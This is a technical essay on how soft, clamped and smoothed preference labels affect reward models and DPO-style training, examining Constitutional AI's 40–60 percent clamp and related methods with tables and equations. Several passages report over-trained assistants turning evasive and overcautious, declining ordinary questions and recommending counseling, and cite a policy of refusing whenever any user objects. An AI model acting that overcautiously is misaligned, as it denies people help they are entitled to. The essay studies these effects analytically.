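A developer might reasonably reply that the assistant has to do something when a user asks about stopping a medicine, and that a compromise is no use. If the developer has decided that the assistant should always give careful information, there is a good argument for a label close to 1, because with a label of 0.60 an assistant that starts out cautious may keep declining almost as often as before. Zhang, Wang and colleagues likewise treat a consistent policy as a legitimate response to disagreement, giving the example of refusing whenever any user thinks the assistant should refuse.

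But a developer can decide to favor A while knowing that 40 percent of people disagree, so the decision is not a claim that A is clearly better. The 0.99 from a single chain comes from neither the developer's decision nor evidence that people agree. In the medicine example, 40 of every 100 chains would produce a label against the developer's policy, with the same certainty as the other 60. If the policy were to refuse, a labeler that leaned toward compliance could produce firm labels in favor of complying. A developer who wants a firm verdict should write the policy into the principle and check that the labeler follows it.

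It would also help to keep the policy separate from the estimate of disagreement. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes something similar for principles. For each contested provision, the constitution would record a main version and one or more minority versions, and how the model should behave would be decided during training and deployment. The paper argues that a constitution containing only the winning versions can't be audited for capture (control by one group).

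For the medicine pair, a dataset could likewise store both a training target of 0.99 for A and an estimate that 60 percent of people prefer A. The developer could then change the policy, or give contested pairs less weight in training, without relabeling the data.

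## What did Constitutional AI's 40–60 percent band do?

When reasoning pushed their labels close to 0 or 1, Bai and colleagues responded by clamping them. They moved every probability above 0.60 down to 0.60 and every probability below 0.40 up to 0.40, so the label $q$ became

$$\min(\max(q,\ 0.40),\ 0.60).$$

Constitutional AI reports that clamping the probabilities to 20–80 percent improved the results slightly and that clamping to 40–60 percent improved them further, so its main results use the narrower band. It also reports that without a clamp, the assistants learned to give "more extreme responses".

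Constitutional AI also mentions sampling several chains of thought for each comparison as another way to get soft labels. On its 438 test comparisons, averaging five chains gave a small gain in accuracy. Sampling five for each training comparison would have required more than 900,000 chains instead of 182,831. The extra computation may be why the paper used the clamp instead, but it doesn't say so.

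### How good is the evidence?

The evidence for the clamp is thin. Constitutional AI lists it among strategies that "qualitatively" seemed to produce better and more diverse responses. The paper gives no win rates for the different bands and no sample responses from an unclamped assistant, and it doesn't define "extreme". It also doesn't report tests of any band narrower than 40–60, so 45–55 might have worked better.

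The finding that soft labels beat hard ones in the direct format has slightly better support, because the paper includes a calibration chart for a 52-billion-parameter labeler. The test behind the chart was fairly demanding, since Bai and colleagues wrote 217 of the 438 comparisons for this paper as harder cases, some with an evasive answer as the worse response. They describe the labels produced after reasoning as poorly calibrated, but give no measurement.

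The results for the finished assistants don't test the clamp on its own either, because the labelers differed in other ways. The assistant trained on reasoned, clamped labels seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on direct labels, but this gap may be partly noise. Crowdworkers made about 10,300 helpfulness comparisons and 8,100 harmlessness comparisons across 24 versions of the assistants. By a rough calculation, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 17 to 19 Elo points, equivalent to a version winning about 52.5 percent of comparisons instead of 50.

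The results show that a narrow band leaves enough information to train on. Both assistants were significantly more harmless than those trained with human feedback, even though one learned harmlessness from labels that never went above 0.60.

Bai and colleagues also found that over-trained assistants were too harsh in response to harmful prompts, or added the same comforting phrases to most of their replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one assistant firmly rejected the idea, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." In the other example, a reply to a question about whether terrorist attacks can be justified ends with "You are valid, valued, and cared for."

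The paper doesn't connect these replies to the "more extreme responses" that come from unclamped labels. It doesn't identify the labels behind them, and it treats over-training as a form of over-optimization, which can happen with any imperfect reward model. Bai and colleagues also addressed harshness by rewriting the principles so that the labeler avoided overreactive or accusatory responses. Unlike the clamp, which changes only how strongly a label favors a response, this changes which response the label favors.

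### What the clamp does to a label

Almost every reasoned label lies outside the band, so clamping turns nearly all of them into 0.60 or 0.40. The label still shows which response the chain favored, but not how strongly. For the invented medicine pair, 60 of 100 chains give 0.60 and 40 give 0.40, so the average label is 0.52. For a pair on which every chain agrees, the average falls from 0.99 to 0.60.

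The table shows the average label for different splits among the chains, with the reward model's best score gap in parentheses. It assumes that the reward model treats similar pairs alike.

| Chains favoring A | No clamp | 20–80 band | 40–60 band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.598 (0.40) | 0.56 (0.24) | 0.52 (0.08) |
| 80% | 0.794 (1.35) | 0.68 (0.75) | 0.56 (0.24) |
| 95% | 0.941 (2.77) | 0.77 (1.21) | 0.59 (0.36) |
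| 100% | 0.990 (4.60) | 0.80 (1.39) | 0.60 (0.41) |

Clamping shrinks large gaps by a larger factor than small ones. Without a clamp, the gap for a unanimous pair is about 12 times the gap for the medicine pair. With the 40–60 band, it is five times as large. A developer couldn't reproduce this by changing the strength of the KL penalty, because that rescales every gap by the same factor.

The clamp limits the damage from a confident mistake. A reward model that memorizes a wrong label of 0.99 learns a gap of 4.60 in the wrong direction, compared with 0.41 for a wrong label of 0.60. This is probably the best argument for clamping single-chain labels, since each one depends heavily on which chain the labeler wrote.

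But clamping doesn't reduce the number of labels a developer needs to learn which response the labeler usually favors. For the medicine pair, where the labeler usually favors A, it cuts the standard deviation of a label from 0.48 to 0.098, and it cuts the average label's distance from 0.50 by the same factor, from 0.098 to 0.02.

Clamping doesn't restore calibration either. Suppose a labeler always gives its preferred response 0.99 but matches an answer key only 85 percent of the time. Its calibration error is 0.14. Clamping to 20–80 reduces the error to 0.05, but clamping to 40–60 increases it to 0.25 because the labeler is now underconfident. The narrower band gives better calibration than the wider one only if the labeler's accuracy is below 70 percent. If the labeler was more accurate than that, better calibration can't explain why 40–60 worked best.

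The answer changes somewhat if the standard is agreement with individual people. Lee and colleagues' labels matched human harmlessness preferences only about 70 percent of the time, midway between 0.60 and 0.80. People may agree with one another even less. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an earlier Anthropic paper, the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of comparisons. By that standard, 0.60 could be close to right on average. But nearly every pair would get that same value, so the labels still wouldn't show which comparisons were contested and which were clear.

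Clamping can also produce exactly the right label by luck, as it would if all the labeler's chains favored A in the medicine pair while people split 60 to 40. But it also gives 0.60 to the pair in which one response recommends a dangerous dose, where 0.99 would be right. Clamping the average of many chains would be less destructive than clamping each chain's label. The average for the medicine pair, 0.598, is already inside the band, so it would not change.

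Research on mathematical reasoning suggests that weakening labels can make reward models worse when the right answer is clear. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares hard and soft labels for reward models that score each step of a solution. The two kinds performed about equally well on noisy data, but hard labels did substantially better after the researchers filtered out unreliable labels. The researchers argue that a step is either correct or not, so a label below 1 for a correct step only adds noise. Their soft labels were also imprecise because they estimated each one from only eight attempts to complete the solution. These models judge single steps rather than pairs of responses, but the argument applies equally to the dose pair.

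### Did the clamp give harmlessness less weight?

It is not obvious why smaller score gaps would make an assistant less extreme. The KL penalty probably isn't the reason. Constitutional AI reused the reinforcement learning settings of Bai, Jones and colleagues, who set the penalty's strength, β, to only 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. At that strength, an assistant that perfectly maximized the objective would almost never write the lower-scoring response, whether the gap was 4.60 or 0.41. Real training stops long before that point, so shrinking every gap equally would probably, at most, have slowed the assistant's movement without changing its direction.

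A possible explanation, which Bai and colleagues don't propose, is that the clamp changed the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness. Their reward model learned from AI labels on harmlessness and human labels on helpfulness, in a ratio of about 4 to 3, and they clamped only the AI labels. For the human labels, Bai, Jones and colleagues had asked crowdworkers how strongly they preferred a response, but used the answers only to discard the weakest preferences. They treated the remaining comparisons as binary and gave them equal weight.

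A hard label therefore starts with a pull of 0.50 on the score gap, while a clamped label starts with 0.10. The table shows these pulls summed over the whole dataset, assuming that every AI label was near 0 or 1 before clamping.

| AI labels | Starting pull of each AI label | Harmlessness share of the total pull |
|---|---|---|
| Unclamped | 0.49 | 57% |
| 20–80 band | 0.30 | 45% |
| 40–60 band | 0.10 | 21% |

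The imbalance lasts beyond the start of training. Training on a hard helpfulness label always widens the gap, but training on a clamped harmlessness label widens it only until it reaches 0.41 and narrows it if it is larger.

Putting less weight on harmlessness could plausibly have made the responses less extreme. Early in a previous Anthropic project, Bai, Jones and colleagues found that many of their assistants gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness, and they partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. Clamping the harmlessness labels would also shift the balance toward helpfulness.

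The explanation also fits the order of the results, which improved as the weight on harmlessness fell, from unclamped reasoned labels to the 20–80 percent band to the 40–60 percent band. It could also help explain why soft labels beat hard ones in the direct format, since a soft label of 0.70 gives harmlessness less weight than a hard label of 1.

A fivefold change in the weight might not matter much, though, if large reward models can keep helpfulness and harmlessness separate. When Bai, Jones and colleagues multiplied the harmlessness part of the loss by 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent for their smallest reward model but by only 1.5 percent for the 52-billion-parameter model. However, accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the difference. About half of the prompts in Constitutional AI's reinforcement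 learning were attempts to elicit harmful responses, so smaller score gaps on those prompts could still have reduced the pressure toward harmlessness.

The assistant trained on clamped labels also seemed slightly less helpful and slightly more harmless than the one trained on direct labels. One would expect the opposite if the clamp had sharply reduced the weight of harmlessness. The raters' instructions might explain the harmlessness score, because raters had to prefer the less evasive of two harmless responses, which could favor a less extreme assistant. But the instructions don't explain the lower helpfulness. The reasoning labeler's better judgment of harm may have mattered more than the weight of its labels.

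### Over-training without near-certain labels

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a few principles about what is best for humanity could replace a longer list. They trained three reward models and used each to train a 175-billion-parameter assistant, starting from the same partly trained model each time.

| Source of the AI labels | Form of the AI labels | Human helpfulness data |
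|---|---|---|
| "Best for humanity" principles, no reasoning | Soft, unclamped | None |
| The same | Rounded to 0 or 1 | 97,706 comparisons |
| Original harmlessness principles, with reasoning | Clamped to 40–60 | 97,706 comparisons |

Each reward model also learned from 97,706 AI-labeled comparisons. Kundu and colleagues rounded the second set of AI labels to match the binary human helpfulness labels. They clamped the third set to allow a more direct comparison with the original Constitutional AI.

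The assistant trained without helpfulness data was at its best after about 250 steps and then became evasive. One prompt asked it to choose between immortality and limitless power. At the start of training, it chose immortality and explained why. By step 500, it said it was not designed to advise on such questions, recommended trusted friends or mental health professionals, and offered counseling resources. This evasiveness looks much like the over-training in the original paper, even though the labels here were soft and came from a labeler that didn't reason. Kundu and colleagues think the missing helpfulness data was the main cause.

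The assistant trained on rounded labels avoided this problem. Crowdworkers found it as helpful as the assistant trained on clamped labels and nearly as harmless. At the start of training, AI labels supplied half of the gradient in its reward model, compared with a sixth in the clamped one. This is evidence that an assistant can do well even when extreme AI labels have a lot of weight. It also suggests that including helpfulness data matters more than softening the AI labels.

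The experiment wasn't designed to test the clamp, and the comparison is heavily confounded. The rounded labels came from questions about traits such as a desire for power, while the clamped ones came from attempts to elicit conventional harms. Rounding direct labels may also produce different mistakes from those a reasoning labeler makes. Even so, the results count against the simple account that near-certain labels cause extreme responses and clamping prevents them.

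### Has anyone tested the clamp since?

No one seems to have published a comparison of clamped and unclamped labels since the original paper. Kundu and colleagues cited the 2022 result as their reason for clamping and didn't train an unclamped version. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compares an assistant trained on principles from members of the American public with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. It follows the original paper's methods exactly and changes only the constitution, so the comparison can't show what effect the clamp has.

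Work outside Anthropic provides only indirect evidence. Lee and colleagues trained a summarization assistant on reasoned labels, and it did well, although they describe no clamp. Their reward model learned only from AI labels, so it wouldn't have needed a clamp if the clamp's main benefit was to keep AI labels from outweighing human labels.

Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* describes a less successful attempt to apply Constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B, using direct preference optimization. The share of successful attacks fell from 71 to 42 percent, but its score on a helpfulness benchmark fell by about 10 percent, and the final model collapsed. The model was much smaller than Anthropic's and was trained differently, so the collapse is weak evidence about the labels.

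Anthropic has since published little about how it makes preference labels. Its January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says that Claude uses the constitution to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that most of the data it used to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was standard chat-based RLHF data. Anthropic didn't say in either publication whether the preference labels were hard, soft or clamped. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a set of recommendations from outside readers, asks the company to publish more about this training process and argues that even a blog-post-level overview would help external researchers.

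## How does label smoothing compare with clamping?

For labels already close to 0 or 1, label smoothing and clamping are almost the same operation. Label smoothing mixes every label with a 50/50 split by a fixed amount, so that no target is exactly 0 or 1. Researchers express that amount in two ways. One is a mixing weight $\lambda$, the share of the new label that comes from the even split:

$$q' = (1-\lambda)\,q + \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

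The other is a flip rate $\varepsilon$, which treats each verdict as having a probability $\varepsilon$ of being the wrong way round:

$$q' = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\,(1-q).$$

The two formulas agree when $\lambda = 2\varepsilon$, so a setting copied from one convention to the other will be wrong by a factor of two. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which trains reward models for generated music, uses a mixing weight of 0.2, which turns a label of 1 into 0.9. Code from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, uses a flip rate, so 0.2 would turn the same label into 0.8.

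Label smoothing with a flip rate of 0.4 (a mixing weight of 0.8) turns a label of 1 into 0.60 and a label of 0 into 0.40, as clamping to 40–60 percent does. It turns a reasoned label of 0.99 into 0.598, while clamping gives 0.60. Constitutional AI's clamp was, in effect, very heavy label smoothing. Without a direct test of the clamp, experiments on smoothing are the closest substitute.

### Moderate labels

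The methods differ when the raw labels are moderate. Clamping does not change a label of 0.55 because it is inside the band. Smoothing with a flip rate of 0.4 moves every label 80 percent of the way toward 0.50, so 0.55 becomes 0.51.

Temperature scaling is a third option. It divides a label's log-odds by a temperature $T$:

$$\log\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A temperature of about 11.3 lowers a raw label of 0.99 to 0.60. The table compares the three methods, each set to give about 0.60 for a raw label of 0.99.

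| Raw label | Clamped to 40–60 | Smoothed, flip rate 0.4 | Temperature 11.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.504 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.509 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.598 | 0.60 |
| 0.99998 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |

Suppose a labeler answers without reasoning and gives well-calibrated labels of 0.60 for the medicine pair and 0.99 for the pair in which one response recommends a dangerous dose. Clamping turns both into 0.60, so the reward model learns the same score gap for each. Smoothing turns them into 0.52 and 0.598, with best gaps of 0.08 and 0.40. The second gap is still five times the first, and a developer can make up for the small size of both by lowering β. For labels given without reasoning, smoothing therefore better preserves the difference between slight and strong preferences, even though it changes the moderate labels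 more.

Clamping works better if the developer averages many reasoning chains before adjusting the label, because the medicine pair's average is already inside the band and clamping leaves it unchanged. Smoothing gives 0.52 whether the developer averages before or after, because the formula is linear in $q$.

Temperature scaling preserves the relative strength of all the labels, but this makes it less useful than it looks. A temperature of 11.3 divides every best score gap by 11.3. For a reward model that fits each label exactly, this is no different from multiplying β by 11.3, so it can't correct uneven distortion. (The match is not exact if the model averages opposing labels on similar pairs.)

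Temperature scaling also preserves differences between extreme labels, though these differences may mean very little. A temperature of 11.3 would leave the verdict-token probabilities in Xu's fact-checking experiment at 0.72 or higher, even though many of those verdicts changed between runs. A label of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so it stays at 1 at any temperature.

### Are 40 percent of the labels wrong?

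The flip rate suggests one justification for a target of 0.60. If a labeler is wrong 40 percent of the time, 0.60 is the correct probability that the response it picked is better.

An error rate of 40 percent would be high but possible. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a noise-tolerant training method, cites studies that found 20 to 40 percent noise in preference data from both people and language models. Lee and colleagues' AI labels disagreed with human harmlessness preferences 30 percent of the time, which would justify a target of 0.70.

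Even 30 percent probably overstates the labeler's errors, because some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. Suppose people depart from a common view on each pair independently and equally often. The 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers would then mean that each person departs from the common view about 25 percent of the time. A labeler that matched 70 percent of such votes would depart from it only about 11 percent of the time, so the right target would be 0.89. This estimate is rough because the two agreement rates come from different comparisons, but it suggests that 0.60 is too cautious as a correction for errors.

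A target of 0.60 is easier to defend for contested comparisons, where the 40 percent represents people who prefer the other response. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li also model mislabeling and uncertainty as different kinds of noise. A single flip rate can't separate them, because it applies the same chance of reversal to the medicine pair, where 40 chains in 100 favor B, and to the dangerous dose, where almost none should favor the wrong response.

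Smoothing can also count the same noise twice. If opposing labels on similar pairs already average about 0.60, smoothing lowers that average to 0.52. Smoothing is more useful if the reward model memorizes each pair, because then nothing else limits the gap between the two responses' rewards.

### Losses built for uncertain labels

Much of the research on uncertain preference labels builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the score gap comes from the assistant's own probabilities:

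$$h = \beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)\;\pi(B \mid x)}.$$

The gap $h$ is positive if training has made A more likely relative to B. When the label favors A, the loss is $-\log\sigma(h)$, the usual reward-model loss with $h$ in place of $\Delta$. As with a reward model, a hard label sets no limit on the gap.

Conservative DPO is label smoothing applied to this loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit it to Mitchell (2023) and write it as

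$$L_{\text{cons}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(h) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-h).$$

The loss is lowest when the gap $h$ equals $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 0.405 for a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.4. If the assistant's gap exceeds that value, training reduces it. A developer with soft labels can replace $1-\varepsilon$ with each pair's own label $q$.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is biased. If random flips have corrupted the labels, minimizing it does not, even on average, lead to the assistant that clean labels would produce. Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it, and then rescales:

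$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(h) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, robust DPO is like using a label of 3 for A when the verdict is for A, and −2 when it is for B. If A is better and 60 of 100 verdicts are for A, the average label is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, the same as a clean hard label. Both methods use a flip rate, but conservative DPO softens the target, while robust DPO removes the softening that the flips caused.

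Robust DPO would therefore train toward complete certainty in A on the medicine pair. This is right if the 40 chains that favored B were mistakes, but not if they reflect a real difference of opinion.

The correction also needs a lot of data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. At a flip rate of 0.4, $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ is 5, so keeping the bound the same takes 25 times as many comparisons as with clean labels. An assistant that memorizes pairs would also do badly with one label per pair, because at that rate the pull toward the labeled winner never falls below 2, however large the gap becomes, and no opposing label on the same pair cancels it.

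Chowdhury and colleagues generated noisy preferences for movie-review text and for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Robust DPO performed better on them than ordinary DPO or DPO with label smoothing. The test favored robust DPO, because the noise had the random form that the method assumes.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) avoids the problem differently. It is the bounded alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed after showing that near-certain preferences can overwhelm the KL penalty. With a soft label, its loss is

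$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\frac{h}{\beta} - \frac{2q-1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $h/\beta$ is the change in the assistant's log-odds of writing A instead of B. The target for that change is proportional to $2q-1$, so it stays finite even when $q = 1$. At β = 0.5, a label of 0.60 multiplies the odds of A by 1.2 and a label of 0.99 multiplies them by 2.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same labels multiply the odds by 2.25 and 9,801.

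Smoothing adds little to IPO because a developer could get the same result by tuning β. Smoothing multiplies $2q-1$ by $1-2\varepsilon$, so a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.4 gives the same target as an unsmoothed label with β five times as large.

Geometric DPO comes from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*. In the DPO loss, it replaces the probability of the preferred response with a weighted geometric average, $\pi(A)^{q}\,\pi(B)^{1-q}$, and swaps the exponents for the other response. The loss then simplifies to

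$$L_{\text{geo}} = -\log\sigma\bigl((2q-1)\,h\bigr).$$

For an even split, $2q-1$ is zero, so the pair has no effect on training. The effect is small for near-even pairs and grows to almost full strength as the label approaches certainty. The next table shows how strongly each loss pulls the gap toward A when the label is 0.60, which ordinary DPO rounds to 1.

| Loss | Pull at a gap of 0 | At a gap of 2 | At a gap of 4 |
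|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.10 | −0.28 | −0.38 |
| Geometric DPO | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Conservative and geometric DPO push the assistant equally hard at the start of training, but only conservative DPO trains it to match the label. Geometric DPO uses the label to weight the push, so contested pairs have less influence. A label of 0.60 still pushes weakly toward A, however strongly the assistant already prefers A.

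### When a better preference model writes worse answers

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* also tested these losses. Results differed most on Plasma Plan, a dataset in which the assistant writes plans for everyday tasks such as seeing a movie. The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model on about 60,000 pairs of plans, many with moderate labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L then judged the trained models' plans against GPT-4's.

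| Training | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 24.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.7% |
| DPO | 66.2% |
| Geometric DPO | 72.4% |

Conservative DPO improved on the starting model but did far worse than ordinary DPO, which ignored the strength of every label. But conservative DPO was the best at predicting which of two plans the labeler preferred, averaged over three test sets. Ordinary DPO predicted 94.0 percent of preferences correctly on pairs like those in training, but only 61.6 percent on pairs that included plans by GPT-4 and 66.3 percent on pairs that included plans by GPT-3.5.

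The researchers attribute the contrast to a mismatch between modeling preferences and generating text. They illustrate this with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions. The training data clustered around two of them, and the larger cluster was in a low-reward region. A model trained with the conservative loss fitted the data accurately, so its highest peak stayed in the low-reward region, while models trained with DPO and geometric DPO shifted toward the high-reward actions.

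This matters because the assistants in the main experiment always wrote the most likely next token. A small, accurate shift in probability changes such an assistant's output only if it changes which token is most likely.

The result depends on the dataset. The gap between DPO and conservative DPO was about 20 points or more on two other versions of Plasma Plan, both with many moderate labels, but under 2 points against GPT-4 on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. The judge was also the model that had supplied the training labels, so the win rates measure success by that model's standards. Some of conservative DPO's deficit may come from the choice of β, since a lower value would have allowed it to move further from the starting model. The best β also differed between methods, at 0.3 for geometric DPO and 0.1 for ordinary DPO.

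Soft labels hurt IPO much less. IPO's win rate against GPT-4 was higher with soft labels than with hard labels on two of the six datasets and lower on the other four, by at most 3.5 points. This is expected, because IPO's loss function has finite targets even with hard labels.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, provide a broader test of fixed smoothing. They trained two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with four direct losses and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with reference answers. The table shows win rates after a correction for length. (SimPO and CPO are relatives of DPO that drop the reference model from the score.)

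| Loss | Mistral, standard | Mistral, smoothed | Llama, standard | Llama, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 40.8% | 41.3% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 43.6% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 44.5% | 48.1% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 35.9% | 35.3% |

Smoothing helped in four cases and hurt in four. For DPO, it changed results by about a point at most, and the uncorrected win rates moved slightly in the opposite direction. Robust DPO scored 28.1 percent on Mistral and 37.3 percent on Llama, no better than ordinary DPO. The labels in this experiment had no artificial flips, and real labeling errors are unlikely to be equally common on every pair.

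Cao and colleagues' own method varies the amount of smoothing from label to label. It estimates the probability that each label is correct from the annotator's overall reliability and the current model's prediction, and uses that probability as the new target. Suppose the annotator is right 90 percent of the time. If the model gives the labeled winner a probability of 0.95, the target is 0.99. If the model gives it only 0.05, the target falls to 0.32, which makes the other response the more likely winner. Used with DPO, the method raised the win rate to 35.5 percent on Mistral and 44.1 percent on Llama.

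The method is a poor fit for contested comparisons, because it assumes that each pair has one true preference and treats labels that disagree with it as errors. Once the model leaned toward A on pairs like the medicine pair, the method would discount the labels that favored B, and the model would become more certain. Cao and colleagues also outperformed DPO when training on MultiPref, a dataset in which much of the disagreement comes from annotators' different tastes, but the assistant's average win rate can rise even if training discards a minority's preferences.

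### Smoothing in reward models

In theory, training a reward model on smoothed labels should lead to the same assistant as conservative DPO if the reward model fits the labels exactly and reinforcement learning finds the best assistant for a given β.

A developer who trains a reward model can choose a very small β for the reinforcement learning. At the 0.001 used in Constitutional AI, even a reward gap of 0.08 keeps pushing the assistant toward A throughout training. Conservative DPO pushes the assistant back once its implicit reward gap exceeds the one the label implies. Smoothing may therefore suit a reward model, which has to estimate preferences, but hurt an assistant trained directly on the same labels.

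*CMI-RewardBench* reports the test closest to the situation of an AI preference labeler. The researchers trained a reward model on up to 110,000 AI-labeled comparisons of music clips, using hard labels, and then fine-tuned it on a few thousand human comparisons. Without smoothing, the model was often confidently wrong about human preferences after the first stage. Its cross-entropy loss on the human test set could exceed 1.2, while always predicting 50/50 would give 0.693. Its accuracy was still 71 to 72 percent, which is compatible with such a high loss. A model that is right 71 percent of the time and always 99 percent confident would have a loss of 1.34.

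The researchers then smoothed the AI labels to 0.9 and 0.1. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning at picking which clip sounded better (musicality) and which followed the prompt more closely (alignment).

| Training | Musicality | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 75.0% | 69.3% |
| Hard AI labels, then human labels | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Smoothed AI labels, then human labels | 77.8% | 74.0% |

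Almost all the benefit of the AI labels for musicality appeared only with smoothing. The test set had 500 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2 points. The researchers also stopped the smoothed run early, after 1.5 passes through the data, so smoothing may not account for the whole gain. But they report that, with smoothing, accuracy on this test set stayed within about a point between 2,000 and 20,000 training steps, while the unsmoothed model was more sensitive to when training stopped. That makes early stopping a less likely explanation for the whole gain.

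Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, tested smoothing in a reward model that reads two responses and predicts the letter of the better one. They show that the smoothed loss for a pair won by A can be rewritten as

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two letters. In other words, smoothing is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus a fixed charge for each unit of gap. With a flip rate of 0.4, the charge cancels four-fifths of the initial pull.

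Label smoothing with a flip rate of 0.1 changed the accuracy of the plain version of their 8-billion-parameter reward model only slightly, raising it from 80.0 to 80.7 percent on RewardBench and lowering it from 80.3 to 79.5 percent on another outside test. The effect on the assistant seemed larger. Its win rate was 4.6 percent before reinforcement learning, and afterward it was 6.8 percent with the unsmoothed reward model and 8.8 percent with the smoothed one. The difference reflects a small number of wins because all these rates are low, but it fits the evidence that two reward models with similar accuracy can produce assistants of different quality.

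Wang, Gan and colleagues also varied the flip rate in their full system, which adds a stage of training on unlabeled response pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench peaked at a rate of 0.1. On test data similar to the training data, the best rate was about 0.01. Both are far below the 0.4 that matches Constitutional AI's clamp. These results make 0.4 unlikely to be a good default, though it may still have suited Constitutional AI, because the best rate should depend on how noisy the labels are and how the developer uses the scores.

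Smoothing limits every gap in the same way, while a margin asks for larger gaps on clearer pairs. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) includes both methods among its baselines for reward-model training and writes the margin loss as

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta - m),$$

where $m$ comes from the difference between the two responses' rewards in the dataset. With a margin of 2, a pair at a gap of 2 still pulls with a strength of 0.50, instead of 0.12 without the margin. This could help a reward model separate the dangerous dose from the medicine pair, but only if the developer has some measure of how much better one response is. Near-certain labels don't supply one.

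Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, added pairs of nearly equal quality to the training data for translation and summarization. When they gave each of these pairs a winner and used ordinary DPO, the assistants stayed closer to their starting models but performed worse. Reasoning labelers give nearly even pairs similarly hard labels, so this is some evidence that such labels do harm when the assistant trains on them directly.

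They then replaced the Bradley–Terry model with models that allow ties. In the Rao–Kupper model, A wins only if its advantage is large enough to notice:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(h - \alpha), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-h - \alpha),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen and colleagues set the threshold $\alpha$ to $\log 3$, about 1.10, so that two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. Trained this way, the assistants could use the tied pairs without the loss in performance. For a preference labeler, the method would require a reliable "tie" verdict, and the judge in *Diverging Preferences* seldom gave one when people disagreed.

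## Can a reasoning labeler be made to report usable probabilities?

If the labeler gives both the medicine pair and the dangerous dose 0.99, clamping, smoothing and temperature scaling can't separate them. To distinguish them, a developer has to get better probabilities from the labeler itself.

### Sampling more chains

The simplest method is self-consistency, which samples several chains for the same comparison and averages their verdicts. With enough chains, the result approaches the averaged probability $\bar p$. If each of $n$ chains ends in a clear verdict, the standard error is

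$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n}}.$$

When $\bar p$ is 0.6, the standard error is 0.22 with five chains and 0.09 with thirty. Five chains will all agree 9 percent of the time, and most of them will favor B 32 percent of the time, so five chains can't reliably show whether a comparison is close. Using five chains instead of one still cuts the expected squared error by 80 percent, because that error is inversely proportional to the number of chains.

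Sampling more chains per pair isn't always the best use of computation. If the reward model treats similar pairs alike, one chain on each of five similar pairs reduces the noise as much as five chains on one pair, and gives the model more varied data. Several chains per pair are most useful when the reward model memorizes individual pairs, or when the developer wants to know which pairs are contested.

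Averaging can also make the verdicts less accurate. Lee and colleagues tried it on summaries, where one greedily decoded chain per order had matched human preferences 78.0 percent of the time. With 16 sampled chains, agreement fell to 76.2 percent at a sampling temperature of 0.3. It kept falling as they raised the temperature, which makes each word choice more random, and reached 72.8 percent at 1.0. Using four chains instead of 16 changed the results by at most 0.4 points.

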